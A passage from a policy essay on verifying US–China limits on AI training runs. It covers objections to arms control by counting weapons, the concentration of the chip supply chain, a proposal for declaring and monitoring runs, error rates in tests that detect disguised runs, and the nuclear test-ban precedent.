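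NIPP (2026), a US defense policy institute, rejects the whole approach. It argues that arms control works by counting and capping weapons, whereas AI is a general-purpose capability that countries build by competing for chips, factories, energy and talent. This is a fair objection to treating models like weapons, but it is less convincing against limits on chips, which governments can count. Belfield points out that many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies, while each type of equipment that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. NIPP is more convincing about motives, because no method of verification will help if the leading country values staying ahead more than a limit on both sides.

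Daley's own proposal is more modest than a cap. The United States and China would declare training runs above a set size in advance and let each other monitor them, but both could keep developing AI. Each would gain some warning of what the other was doing, but only if it detected a run before the run finished. A government that learns of a run after its rival has trained and copied the model can no longer prevent anything.

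Even with these measurements, someone would have to decide how much uncertainty is acceptable. An engineer would be impressed by a test that catches 87 percent of disguised runs in a day, but an opponent of the agreement could point to the other 13 percent. Daley recommends that both sides agree beforehand on which kinds of cheating to test for, have independent teams repeat the tests, and publish the error rates while keeping the methods private. Opponents could still object, but they would have to dispute measured results instead of suggesting a new way to cheat each time an agreement came close.

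The precedent for such joint testing is the work of a group of scientists who spent two decades developing ways to detect nuclear tests before governments adopted many of their ideas in the 1996 test-ban treaty. Joint testing for AI could not take that long, because at the same threefold yearly fall in compute, a threshold that both sides tested and accepted today would be 27 times too high in three years.
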